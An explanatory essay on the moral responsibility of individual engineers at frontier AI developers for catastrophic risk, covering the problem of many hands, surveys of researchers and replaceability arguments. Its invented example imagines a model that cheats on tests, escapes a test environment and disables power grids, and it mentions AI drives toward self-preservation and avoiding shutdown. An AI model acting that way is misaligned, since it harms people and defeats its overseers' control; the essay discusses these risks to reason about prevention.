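# The individual responsibility of AI researchers and engineers for catastrophic risk

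## What does it mean to hold one person responsible for a risk that many create?

The individual responsibility of AI researchers and engineers for catastrophic risk is what each person who builds the most capable AI systems owes to everyone those systems could harm. Several thousand people do this work, most of them at frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these people say publicly that the technology could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In September 2026 he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

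In this debate, a catastrophic risk is the chance of harm as severe as mass death or lasting loss of human control, up to extinction. California's *Labor Code section 1107* sets a much lower threshold. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

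*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes four ways AI could cause catastrophic harm. Someone could deliberately use a model to cause it, for instance by making a pathogen. Competition could push companies or armies into deploying systems they know to be unsafe. A developer could have an accident, as the operators of Chernobyl did. Or people could lose control of AI systems more intelligent than they are. An engineer's part in the harm depends a good deal on which of these happens, because an accident may result from the engineer's own mistake, while a terrorist who misuses a model is a stranger who has decided to kill.

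According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control requires a model that can undermine human control, has a propensity to do so, and is in a setting that gives it the opportunity. At a frontier developer, different people work on each of these conditions.

### Who builds a frontier model

Developers start by collecting, cleaning and filtering data. In pre-training, they feed it to a neural network for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the network's internal connections each time the network makes a mistake. They then refine the network in post-training, largely by rewarding the outputs people want and penalising the rest. Engineers add filters, tools and an interface. The company releases the system to customers or uses it only internally, and staff continue to monitor and update it. The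 *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Job titles vary between companies, but the division of labour looks roughly like this:

| Role | Work | Knows | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher | Designs the network and the training recipe | How fast abilities are growing, often before anyone outside | Their own experiments |
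| Infrastructure engineer | Keeps the chips and software running | The state of the run, but little about how the model behaves | The run, until a colleague restarts it |
| Safety researcher | Tries to make the model behave as intended, and looks for signs that it does not | Where the methods fail | Little directly; a bad finding can delay a release if managers act on it |
| Evaluator | Tests for dangerous abilities | What the model did in tests, and which tests nobody had time for | Their own sign-off, where the company requires one |
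| Manager | Sets a team's priorities and deadlines | Which warnings came up and what happened to them | The team's project |
| Executive | Decides what to train, release and pay for | Summaries from everyone else, and the commercial position | The whole run or release, subject to the board and investors |

The people closest to a danger usually can't stop the work for long. That power belongs to people who learn of the danger second-hand. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an exception, the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American warships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine that was out of radio contact and carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain and the political officer both had to consent to a launch, and both did. Arkhipov, who commanded the whole flotilla and happened to be aboard, talked the captain into waiting for orders. His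 objection was enough because he had the rank and because the launch depended on a single decision made aboard the submarine. Hardly anyone below the top of a frontier AI developer is in that position.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Ruth, an invented infrastructure engineer, maintains the software that restarts a training run when chips fail. Close to a deadline, she switches off a slow logging step to speed up the run by four percent. A safety team was using those logs to check whether the model cheats on its tests. Eighteen months later, a successor to that model breaks out of a test environment and disables several countries' power grids, killing many thousands of people. Is Ruth responsible for those deaths?

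The answer depends on what "responsible" means, and its senses overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes a continuing debate over what separates moral responsibility from the other kinds. Still, it helps to distinguish four senses.

Ruth is *causally* responsible, roughly, if the grids would have stayed up had she left the logs on. She is *morally* responsible if she also deserves blame, which depends on what she knew and what choice she had. If nobody had told her that anyone read the logs, and she had no reason to ask, she could be one of the causes of the disaster and still be blameless. *Role* responsibility, an idea from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, covers the tasks that come with a position. If Ruth's job includes telling other teams before she changes what a run records, she failed in her role by keeping quiet, and would have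 failed even if the model had turned out harmless. She is *legally* responsible if a court or regulator could punish her or make her pay. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects to treating legal responsibility as a substitute for the other kinds, because a focus on who must pay compensation leaves out, among other things, whether anyone has to answer for what they did.

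Ruth's story so far has concerned backward-looking responsibility, which means being open to blame or punishment for something that has happened. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to help prevent something that has not happened yet, and it applies to Ruth on the afternoon when she is deciding about the logs. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, a study of how people judge causes, illustrates the difference with a siege in which police marksmen shot a barrister. The backward-looking question is who answers for his death, and the forward-looking question is what the police owed, before the shooting, to the bystanders, the relatives and their own officers.

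Blame normally requires that a person did something wrong, and neglecting a forward-looking responsibility is one way of doing wrong. *The Food Warden*, a study of safety in synthetic biology, adds a distinction from the philosopher Robert Goodin: a duty prescribes an action, while a responsibility prescribes an outcome. Ruth has a duty to tell the safety team about the logs, and she can discharge it with a two-line message. Ensuring that the model never harms anyone is a responsibility in Goodin's sense, and no infrastructure engineer could guarantee it. A critic who says that AI workers "are responsible" for preventing a catastrophe may mean that they must take particular actions or that they must secure that outcome.

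### Many hands

Ruth was one of hundreds of people who worked on that model. When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it becomes hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the group as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distorted the idea of responsibility, and he wanted to keep asking what each person did.

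Thompson's later restatement, *Designing Responsibility* (2017), argues that if only the organisation answers for a harm, its members are all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did. The organisational view comes naturally in AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave primary responsibility for most AI risks to developers and to governance bodies such as regulators, neither of which is a person. But individuals ultimately bear the cost of a fine on a company and have to carry out any reform.

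Thompson applies the ordinary test of responsibility to each person involved. A person is responsible for an outcome to the extent that her acts or omissions helped cause it and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He devotes most of his argument to showing that the usual excuses do little to reduce a person's responsibility.

A person can be a cause of a harm without being *the* cause, and whether anyone counts as the cause depends on how the harm is described. There may be no one person who caused "the collapse of the power grids", but it is easy to identify who removed the records that would have shown the model cheating. Thompson does not accept replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work, as a blanket excuse, because it would then excuse everyone in turn.

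Ignorance excuses people only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who didn't foresee Ruth's particular shortcut is therefore not excused if he should have known that such shortcuts were likely. Thompson's example is a workplace with strong incentives to finish as fast as possible, which also fairly describes a company racing its rivals to the next model.

Officials who say they were compelled usually mean that they disliked their options, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, said publicly that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. On Thompson's view, we still have to ask what else the company could realistically have done under that pressure, such as spending more on safety while it competed.

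Thompson concedes that the harm from a great organisational failure can exceed the total harm for which the individuals could fairly be blamed. Ruth's shortcut, her manager's deadline and the executive's inattention are ordinary faults, and even together they don't justify blaming the three for thousands of deaths. Thompson proposes appointing particular people to monitor how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if the job is neglected. These overseers must be both independent and well informed, which he admits is difficult because inside knowledge tends to come from friendships within the organisation. How far such arrangements can replace individual conscience is a separate dispute.

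In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers. Being accountable here means stepping forward to answer for a harm one is to blame for. Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues reworked the four barriers for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022).

- Many hands is the first barrier, and it operates at several levels. No one in a company makes all the decisions about a program, separate teams write its parts, the program depends on other programs, and the hardware can fail too. Machine learning makes this worse because developers build on models that other people have already trained, which are themselves the work of many hands. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing a harm through all this as a solvable technical problem.
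- "Bugs" are the second. Programmers speak of errors as a natural hazard for which nobody is at fault. With a statistical system the excuse is more plausible: if a skin-cancer detector has an expected accuracy of 94 percent, its makers can file any single missed cancer under the other six. Standards do move, however. Once better debugging tools exist, yesterday's inevitable error becomes today's negligence.
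- The computer can also serve as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal role but intends nothing. Systems that plan and act for themselves make this move more tempting. "The model escaped" would be a true account of Ruth's disaster, and it would leave out Ruth, her manager and whoever approved the test.
- Finally, there is ownership without liability. Software companies own and profit from their products while disclaiming responsibility for them, typically in the terms that a customer accepts with a click.

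### Why catastrophe strains ordinary blame

Thompson's cases are mostly disasters that could be investigated afterwards, such as an oil spill, a financial crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001. An AI catastrophe has not happened, so there is little basis for assigning blame. *Gone with the Wind*, a paper on contamination by genetically modified crops, lists the usual conditions for backward-looking responsibility as freedom of action, capacity, foreseeability, wrongdoing and causality. The last three depend on knowledge. If a farmer plants a crop that nobody yet knows to be harmful, it is hard to say whether he could have foreseen the damage or did anything wrong.

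AI workers are better informed than that farmer, but they disagree about the risk. Some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the abilities to cause it, or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects some of the estimates. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of something going badly wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. In a 2023 survey of researchers, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. These estimates cover different events under different assumptions, so averaging them would not be meaningful, but they make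 it hard for anyone in the field to claim they never considered the danger.

If blame depends on what people believe, then a researcher who openly puts the risk above 10 percent and keeps working is more blameworthy than a colleague who never thought about it. This would reward researchers for not thinking about the risk. Thompson's account of negligence can avoid this problem because it makes the standard of care depend partly on how much is at stake. With stakes this high, the colleague had a duty to learn about the risk.

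Small contributions to a risk are also hard to see. Suppose Ruth's shortcut raised the chance of extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, yet no one could name a victim. If the catastrophe never came, she would probably never learn that she had raised the risk.

And if it did come, there might be nobody to hold her to account. The political scientist Mark Bovens, whose work Cooper and colleagues draw on, treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, a body that can demand explanations, pass judgment and perhaps impose sanctions. Extinction would leave neither actor nor forum. A lasting loss of human control might leave people alive but no court with any power over what had happened. The threat of punishment after such an event can't deter anyone beforehand either. Courts and inquiries would still function after lesser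 disasters, like those in the California definition. For the most extreme outcomes, responsibility is almost entirely forward-looking and concerns what people like Ruth ought to do while the outcome is still open.

### What an AI worker might owe

Careful work is the least controversial thing to hold one person responsible for, and for Ruth it means finding out who uses the logs. Dent (2018), in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, argues that researchers must think through the likely and unlikely results of their choices and be candid about assumptions and limits, because the people who deploy a system generally can't check these for themselves. He was writing about everyday harms, such as biased data and drivers who trust their cars too much. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) applies the idea to catastrophic risk and proposes a code of eight principles,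 including radical transparency, regular audits of one's own uncertainty, and red-teaming, which means trying hard to break a safety claim before relying on it.

If her manager wants the logs off anyway, she could object to him, the safety team or someone above them both. She could go further and decline to make the change. Conscientious refusal means declining a task on moral grounds, openly and at some personal sacrifice, so quietly working slower wouldn't count.

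She could also resign. Complicity is the responsibility a person acquires for other people's wrongs by knowingly taking part in them or helping. Resigning would end her complicity only in what the company does next, and it would also end her access. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left in September 2026 with a long public post accusing both companies of acting irresponsibly.

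Coxon's post was both a resignation and a public warning, but a person can do one without the other. Hubinger and Marks backed parts of the post while keeping their jobs, and Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Nolan. Whistleblowing is more specific than voicing alarm, because it means disclosing wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to someone who may be able to stop it. For Ruth, that might mean telling a regulator about the missing logs.

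The remaining possibility is to support rules from outside. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The letter was a public appeal for others to act. A self-binding pledge would commit the signatories themselves, for example to leave if their employer dropped a particular safeguard. Ruth and her colleagues could also campaign for licensure, which applies to doctors but not to the people who train frontier models. Under licensure, the law reserves certain work for people whom a professional board has admitted and may later expel.

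## What do AI researchers say about their own responsibility?

People who survey AI researchers rarely ask them whether they would refuse a task, resign or warn a regulator. They usually ask how dangerous AI is and who ought to deal with it. Most respondents agree that those who create AI systems should answer for the effects, and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But most respondents work at universities, and the statements they agree with are vague enough that Ruth could accept them all without changing how she works.

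### Whom experts hold responsible

The newest figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and took part between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. They rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each of 24 AI risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). The rating combined obligation (how far the actor should lead the effort), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how much it contributes to the harm).

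The experts gave developers of general-purpose models median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks. They rated governments, regulators and standards bodies about as high. Members of the public affected by AI got 2 or 3 on most risks. For vulnerability, the experts rated the public and AI users at 4 or 5 on almost every risk, and general-purpose developers typically at 3 or 4.

A gap between vulnerability and responsibility is normal. Airline passengers are more vulnerable to a crash than the engineers who designed the plane, and nobody expects passengers to inspect it. But aviation has mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, which give those responsible strong reasons to protect passengers. The research team argues that AI has few such mechanisms, so a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. *Unmitigated?*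 (2026), a companion study of the world's largest companies, compared the experts' ratings with the risks that companies acknowledge and found no apparent relationship.

One panellist held developers primarily responsible because "they decide the model design, structure, critical parameters". At a frontier developer, particular people make those decisions, but the study gives no way to divide the company's score among Ruth, her manager and the executive. The combined rating also hides that many of these people have more obligation than capability. An evaluator who finds a dangerous ability may have a strong obligation to act but almost no capability to stop the release. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate the three components. They also regard the experts' disagreements about responsibility as largely normative, so more data wouldn't resolve them.

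The panel was probably more worried than AI researchers in general. On average, its members gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing, within five years, a catastrophe such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them (20 percent) completed the survey. The other participants volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk tend to think about it a lot.

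### What researchers agree to

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, came closer to asking researchers about themselves. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses. Two thirds agreed that "the people who create AI systems should be held responsible" for those systems' real-world impacts. This surprised the team, because developers of earlier technologies had often found it easy to pass responsibility on to users.

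Agreeing with the statement commits a respondent to less than it seems to. "The people who create AI systems" could mean engineers or executives, and some respondents may have pictured a company. People are held responsible after the fact, so a respondent could agree and still see no duty to do anything now. The real-world impacts also include harms as different as a biased hiring tool and human extinction.

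The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of 3,718 answers, 3.4 percent mentioned existential risk and 4 percent mentioned alignment and control. Malicious use (10.6 percent) and misuse (9.9 percent) came up most often. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets. That seems a little too strong, because respondents could name only their greatest worry. Someone who chose misinformation might also think there is a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, as 38 percent of researchers did in the 2023 survey.

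Nearly a quarter of the answers concerned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use of AI. The team sees some evidence of a division of moral labour, in which scientists are responsible for the research and society is responsible for its uses. This is in some tension with the two thirds who would hold creators responsible. Researchers may accept responsibility in principle but imagine someone else causing the harm. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), the team's first report on the survey, noted that researchers and the public differ on who should ensure that people use AI safely.

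Just over half of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is inevitable. The survey team did not define the term, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely than the doubters to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Yet 5 percent of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of the doubters. A researcher who is certain that AGI is coming has less reason to think her own choices affect whether it arrives, though she might still affect how safe it is.

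For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part in the survey. Of these, 77 percent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". On a five-point scale where 5 meant strong agreement, safety researchers averaged 4.71, academics 3.95 and people in industry 3.71.

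The groups differed much more over whether catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry 3.57, and 43 percent of all respondents agreed. Since 77 percent agreed with the first statement, at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. But the overlap shows how little the first statement commits anyone to. A person can agree that researchers in general should be concerned without accepting a duty of her own or doing anything about the risk.

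The figures for safety researchers come from at most ten or so people, about 9 percent of the sample. Their averages on all nine of Field's statements are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most had come through a fellowship in AI safety. Their answers differ so much from everyone else's that the difference is probably real, but the group is too small to measure it precisely.

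Field also found that about 63 percent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests that scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. Scepticism could just as easily cause the unfamiliarity, since people who think a danger is overblown don't usually read up on it. Field also gave respondents short passages about AI risk, which barely changed their views.

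If high stakes create a duty to find out about a danger, as Thompson's account of negligence implies, these results suggest that the field is falling short of that duty. But people can understand an idea without knowing the technical term for it. In the same survey, 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

The 38 percent figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed the field several times. In 2023 it asked 2,778 researchers for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". O'Donovan and colleagues object that this treats respondents as forecasters with privileged knowledge and hides how uncertain they are. The answers also depended heavily on wording. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* points out that respondents expected machines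 to outperform humans at every task by 2047 but not to fully automate human occupations until 2116. Those are nearly the same event, so the extinction estimates are best read as a sign that many researchers take the possibility seriously. The estimates don't show what respondents think researchers should do about it.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

Most people who receive these surveys ignore them. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started, and only 5.3 percent finished. The two thirds who agreed, out of 4,260 analysed responses, are about 2,840 people, or just under 3 percent of those invited. The large majority of the others never gave a usable answer, and the rest disagreed or were neutral.

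It is hard to know which way this tilts the results. People who feel responsible for AI's effects are presumably more willing to answer a questionnaire about responsibility, which would inflate the agreement. Field worries that people already interested in safety were more likely to reply. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she guessed that such surveys attract more junior people.

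A larger problem is that few of the respondents are frontier AI workers, the people whose obligations are in question. In O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, 77 percent worked in universities or research organisations, and academics' views can't simply stand in for those of company staff. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* reports that experts at universities are much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies will use AI responsibly. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to think the public worries too much about AI's risks.

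One earlier survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), did include people from the companies. Researchers contacted 92 experts from AGI developers, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. They rated 50 statements about what the companies should do, so an engineer could agree with every one without considering her own position. The letter that employees of frontier developers signed in July 2026 is better evidence that concern is common among them, but it can't show what the employees who didn't sign think.

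### Where practitioners place responsibility

Interviewers have reached far fewer people than surveys have, but they have learned more about how those people reason. For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 people in Australia, a third each from universities, government and private companies. The interviewees worked on projects including government chatbots, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. They attributed ethical responsibility to many parties and only a limited share to themselves. In their view, powerful organisations set the terms of a project, users did what they liked with the product, and the system could develop in ways its makers didn't control. They saw themselves as mediators with technical expertise but little say over the big decisions.

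This is how the problem of many hands looks from inside, and much of Ruth's account is accurate. She didn't set the deadline or decide to release the model. But her manager and the executive could each describe their own limits just as accurately, and the responsibility the three of them accept might add up to much less than the whole. Interviews with 40 developers for *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023) suggest another way that responsibility gets lost. The developers had some authority to intervene on ethical grounds, but they often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they were making, much as Ruth probably thought of the logging step as a question about speed.

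Some researchers would rather leave policy to others. Nathan and Hyams interviewed fifteen researchers, many very senior, about half in AI and half in biotechnology, for *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (2022). They describe an "engineering mindset", a curiosity about how things work that displaces interest in how to govern them. One senior AI researcher found policy boring and distressing and wished he could avoid thinking about it. A computer scientist said colleagues knew that someone would have to build institutions to control AGI, "but they're just thinking that it's somebody else's job".

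The interviewees tended to present themselves as exceptions, with many views on governance where their colleagues had none. Nathan and Hyams suggest that scientists may care more than they admit to one another, so each wrongly feels alone. Another explanation they offer is that the people who agree to be interviewed about catastrophic risk may be the ones who care, which is the same selection problem that affects the surveys.

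The interviewees also tended to worry about fields neighbouring their own. For example, a researcher who had watched safety norms develop for DNA synthesis was amazed that protein design had none. Nathan and Hyams worry that the people with the most power over a technology in its early stages neglect that power, while those interested in its dangers have little influence over it. Early neglect matters because a technology becomes harder to change once others depend on it.

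The clearest case of someone disputing the "somebody else's job" view also came from biotechnology. A scientist who helped set up a consortium of DNA synthesis companies recalled having to "stare down" people who argued that a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to a customer who released it. An AI developer could make much the same argument about a terrorist who uses its model, but it would be about as unconvincing.

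The researchers in these interviews might answer differently now, because it was easier to leave responsibility for AGI to others when it seemed four decades away. Nathan and Hyams submitted their paper in January 2021 and cited a survey in which the median researcher expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2061. By 2023 the median forecast had moved to 2047.

### From concern to action

In the autumn of 2019, a survey of 524 machine learning researchers on the ethics and governance of AI did ask about a personal sacrifice. According to *AI Engineers Weigh In on AI Ethics*, 58 percent strongly opposed developing weapons driven by AI, and 31 percent said they would quit a job that made them work on such weapons. Many of those who strongly opposed the weapons therefore did not say they would quit.

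The 31 percent figure is also probably too high as a prediction of conduct. Respondents could say yes without consequence, and most were unlikely ever to face the choice. An engineer who did face it might have a mortgage, a visa that depends on her employer, and a manager who describes the project as purely defensive. Weapons work is also easier to recognise than a contribution to catastrophic risk. Ruth, for example, would have to decide whether switching off some logs was serious enough to resign over.

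The respondents trusted OpenAI more than any other leading AI company, followed by Microsoft, DeepMind and Google. In 2019 a researcher who worried about the military could see those companies as the responsible place to work. Seven years later, Coxon's resignation post criticised OpenAI and one other company.

IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a study by scholars at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo of 421 software developers surveyed in 2024. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project they had worked on at their current company, so they had stayed despite their regret. The finding doesn't show how many had objected first, or whether staying was wrong.

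Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 for *It's about power*, asking what they felt able to do about their concerns. The engineers came from five continents, and some worked in non-profits or in firms outside the technology industry. They easily named concerns, which ranged from privacy to military uses, but their own insecure positions and their organisations' incentives limited what they could do. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve the problem they had raised. Widder and colleagues conclude that helping engineers spot ethical problems is not enough, and that they also need collective power to act on them.

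## Does it matter what one engineer does if someone else would take the job?

Engineers who feel powerless over a project can find some comfort in that. If they left, the company would hire someone else and the work would go on as before. Tony Blair defended British arms sales in much the same way in 2002. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* quotes him as saying the result would be "that someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Applied to Ruth, the argument runs:

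1. An act is wrong only if it makes things go worse than they otherwise would.
2. If Ruth turns down her job, someone else will take it and do the same work.
3. So things go no worse if Ruth does the work.
4. So Ruth does nothing wrong by doing it.

The argument that an engineer does nothing wrong by taking a job someone else would take is logically valid, so a critic has to reject either the factual claim that someone else would do the same work or the moral claim that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse. At least one of these claims must be false. Otherwise, as Thompson objected, the excuse would cover everyone in turn. It would even excuse a hired killer, since someone else is always willing to do the job.

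### Would someone else do the same work?

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". In his example, a scientist takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that his country would do better to drop the research, but says, correctly, that someone else would do it if he didn't. Glover agrees that consequences should settle the matter, so he looks for consequences the scientist has missed.

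The scientist could do more useful research elsewhere, whereas the other applicants probably aren't choosing jobs by their usefulness to society. If he takes the post, colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons work. If he refuses on principle, he slightly discredits that work and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite, while a rival who merely failed to get the job would do neither. He might instead plan to take the post and work slowly, though not slowly enough to get fired, but Glover warns that someone who lies all day at work will find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

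A small effect can also set off more of the same, which Glover calls a spiral. When a few people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. Refusals might spread the same way, but Glover admits we usually can't tell where a spiral will start or how fast it will go. He also concedes side effects won't always favour refusal. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do best to take the job.

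Few AI engineers are that short of alternatives. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives further reasons to doubt that turning down a job makes no difference. An offer suggests that the company expects Ruth to do the job better than the next candidate, so she may do more harm if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that talent is scarce. If Ruth's replacement leaves another AI company, that company has to fill his old job, and so on until someone new enters the industry or a job stays empty.

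One person's choice may usually have no effect but occasionally have a large one. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan describes a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Out of every 25 customers, 24 have no effect on the next order, while one triggers an order for 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know which she is should expect to cause, on average, the purchase of one chicken. Similarly, Ruth's refusal would probably leave her company's schedule unchanged, but it could be the one that makes a manager postpone a project.

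### Putting a number on one engineer

Suppose frontier AI has a 10 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, which is 800 million expected deaths. If 2,000 engineers share responsibility equally, one of them, Ruth, is responsible for 400,000 of those deaths. If her replacement would have done 90 percent of the same work, her taking the job accounts for only the remaining tenth, or 40,000 expected deaths.

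Accounting for replaceability cuts the estimated harm by nine tenths, but the remaining number of deaths is still horrifying. The estimate would fall to a single death only if a replacement would do 99.99975 percent of Ruth's work. But the calculation is fragile, starting with the division by 2,000.

Glover gives an example in which it makes sense to divide a harm among the people who cause it. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week they have qualms, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit thinks he has harmed no one, yet the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when many such acts add up to a noticeable harm, each act counts as a fraction of that harm rather than as zero.

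In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a hundred miners trapped by floodwater, who can be lifted out if four people stand on a platform. You could be the fourth, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself while a fifth person takes your place. If you count your share of the rescue, you get credit for 25 lives and should stay. But then the ten die, even though the hundred would have been saved without you. Parfit calls counting shares a mistake in moral mathematics, because what matters is the difference you make.

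For Ruth, that means comparing the risk if she takes the job with the risk if she doesn't. Forty thousand expected deaths corresponds to a one-in-200,000 difference in the probability of extinction, which nobody knows how to measure. The 2,000 people also don't contribute equally to the risk. A researcher who finds a much more efficient way to train models may affect it more than several hundred colleagues combined, and some staff may not affect it at all.

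Ruth's work might instead affect only *when* a dangerous system arrives. Say 2,000 engineers need two years to build it, and losing one would slow the rest in proportion. Her absence would delay the system by about nine hours. If the delay doesn't make the system safer, Ruth has no effect on whether the catastrophe happens. If each year of delay would cut the risk by one percentage point, nine hours would prevent about 80,000 expected deaths, or 8,000 after allowing for the 90 percent replacement. The same facts about Ruth can therefore give an estimate of 40,000 expected deaths, 8,000 or none, depending on how the risk works.

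If Ruth moved to a safety team and her work reduced the risk, the same calculation would estimate lives saved instead of lives lost. Her replaceability would then reduce her credit, just as it reduced her blame. Someone who uses replaceability to excuse work on capabilities, meaning work that makes models more powerful, can't ignore it when claiming credit for work on safety.

It is still unreasonable to round the answer down to zero. Parfit imagines engineers who ignore any one-in-a-million chance that a reactor component will fail catastrophically on a given day. With many components in many reactors, there would soon be a catastrophe. Ruth can't use the worked example to estimate how many deaths to expect from her job, but it shows that "someone else would do most of it" is a poor defence when the stakes are this high.

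### Can work be wrong if it makes no difference?

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife works to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George objects to such weapons. The older man replies that the research will continue regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who would speed it up.

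The philosopher Bernard Williams invented George for *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, a 1973 book he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George's case for taking the job is harder to argue with than Ruth's because his replacement would do more harm than he would. If only consequences count, George should obviously take the job, and Williams doubted that this could be right. He thought this view left out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. Without that idea, we are left with what he called negative responsibility, the view that anyone who knowingly holds back when acting would have led to a better outcome is responsible for the worse one.

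In Williams's companion example, soldiers in a South American town are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free the rest if Jim, a visiting botanist, kills one. If Jim declines, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams grants that the captives' relatives could truthfully tell Jim he might have prevented the deaths. But Jim's refusal wouldn't make Pedro shoot, and the captain would be lying if he said Jim had left him no alternative. By the same reasoning, if a careful engineer stays out of AI and a careless one builds something lethal, the careful engineer might have prevented it but didn't make the careless one build it.

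Glover replies that people who keep their hands clean often leave others worse off by doing so. He retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel is pulling an old woman out of a lake of fire by an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners catch hold, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover thinks we confuse judging people with judging acts. Admiring a man who can't bring himself to shoot doesn't require agreeing that he chose correctly.

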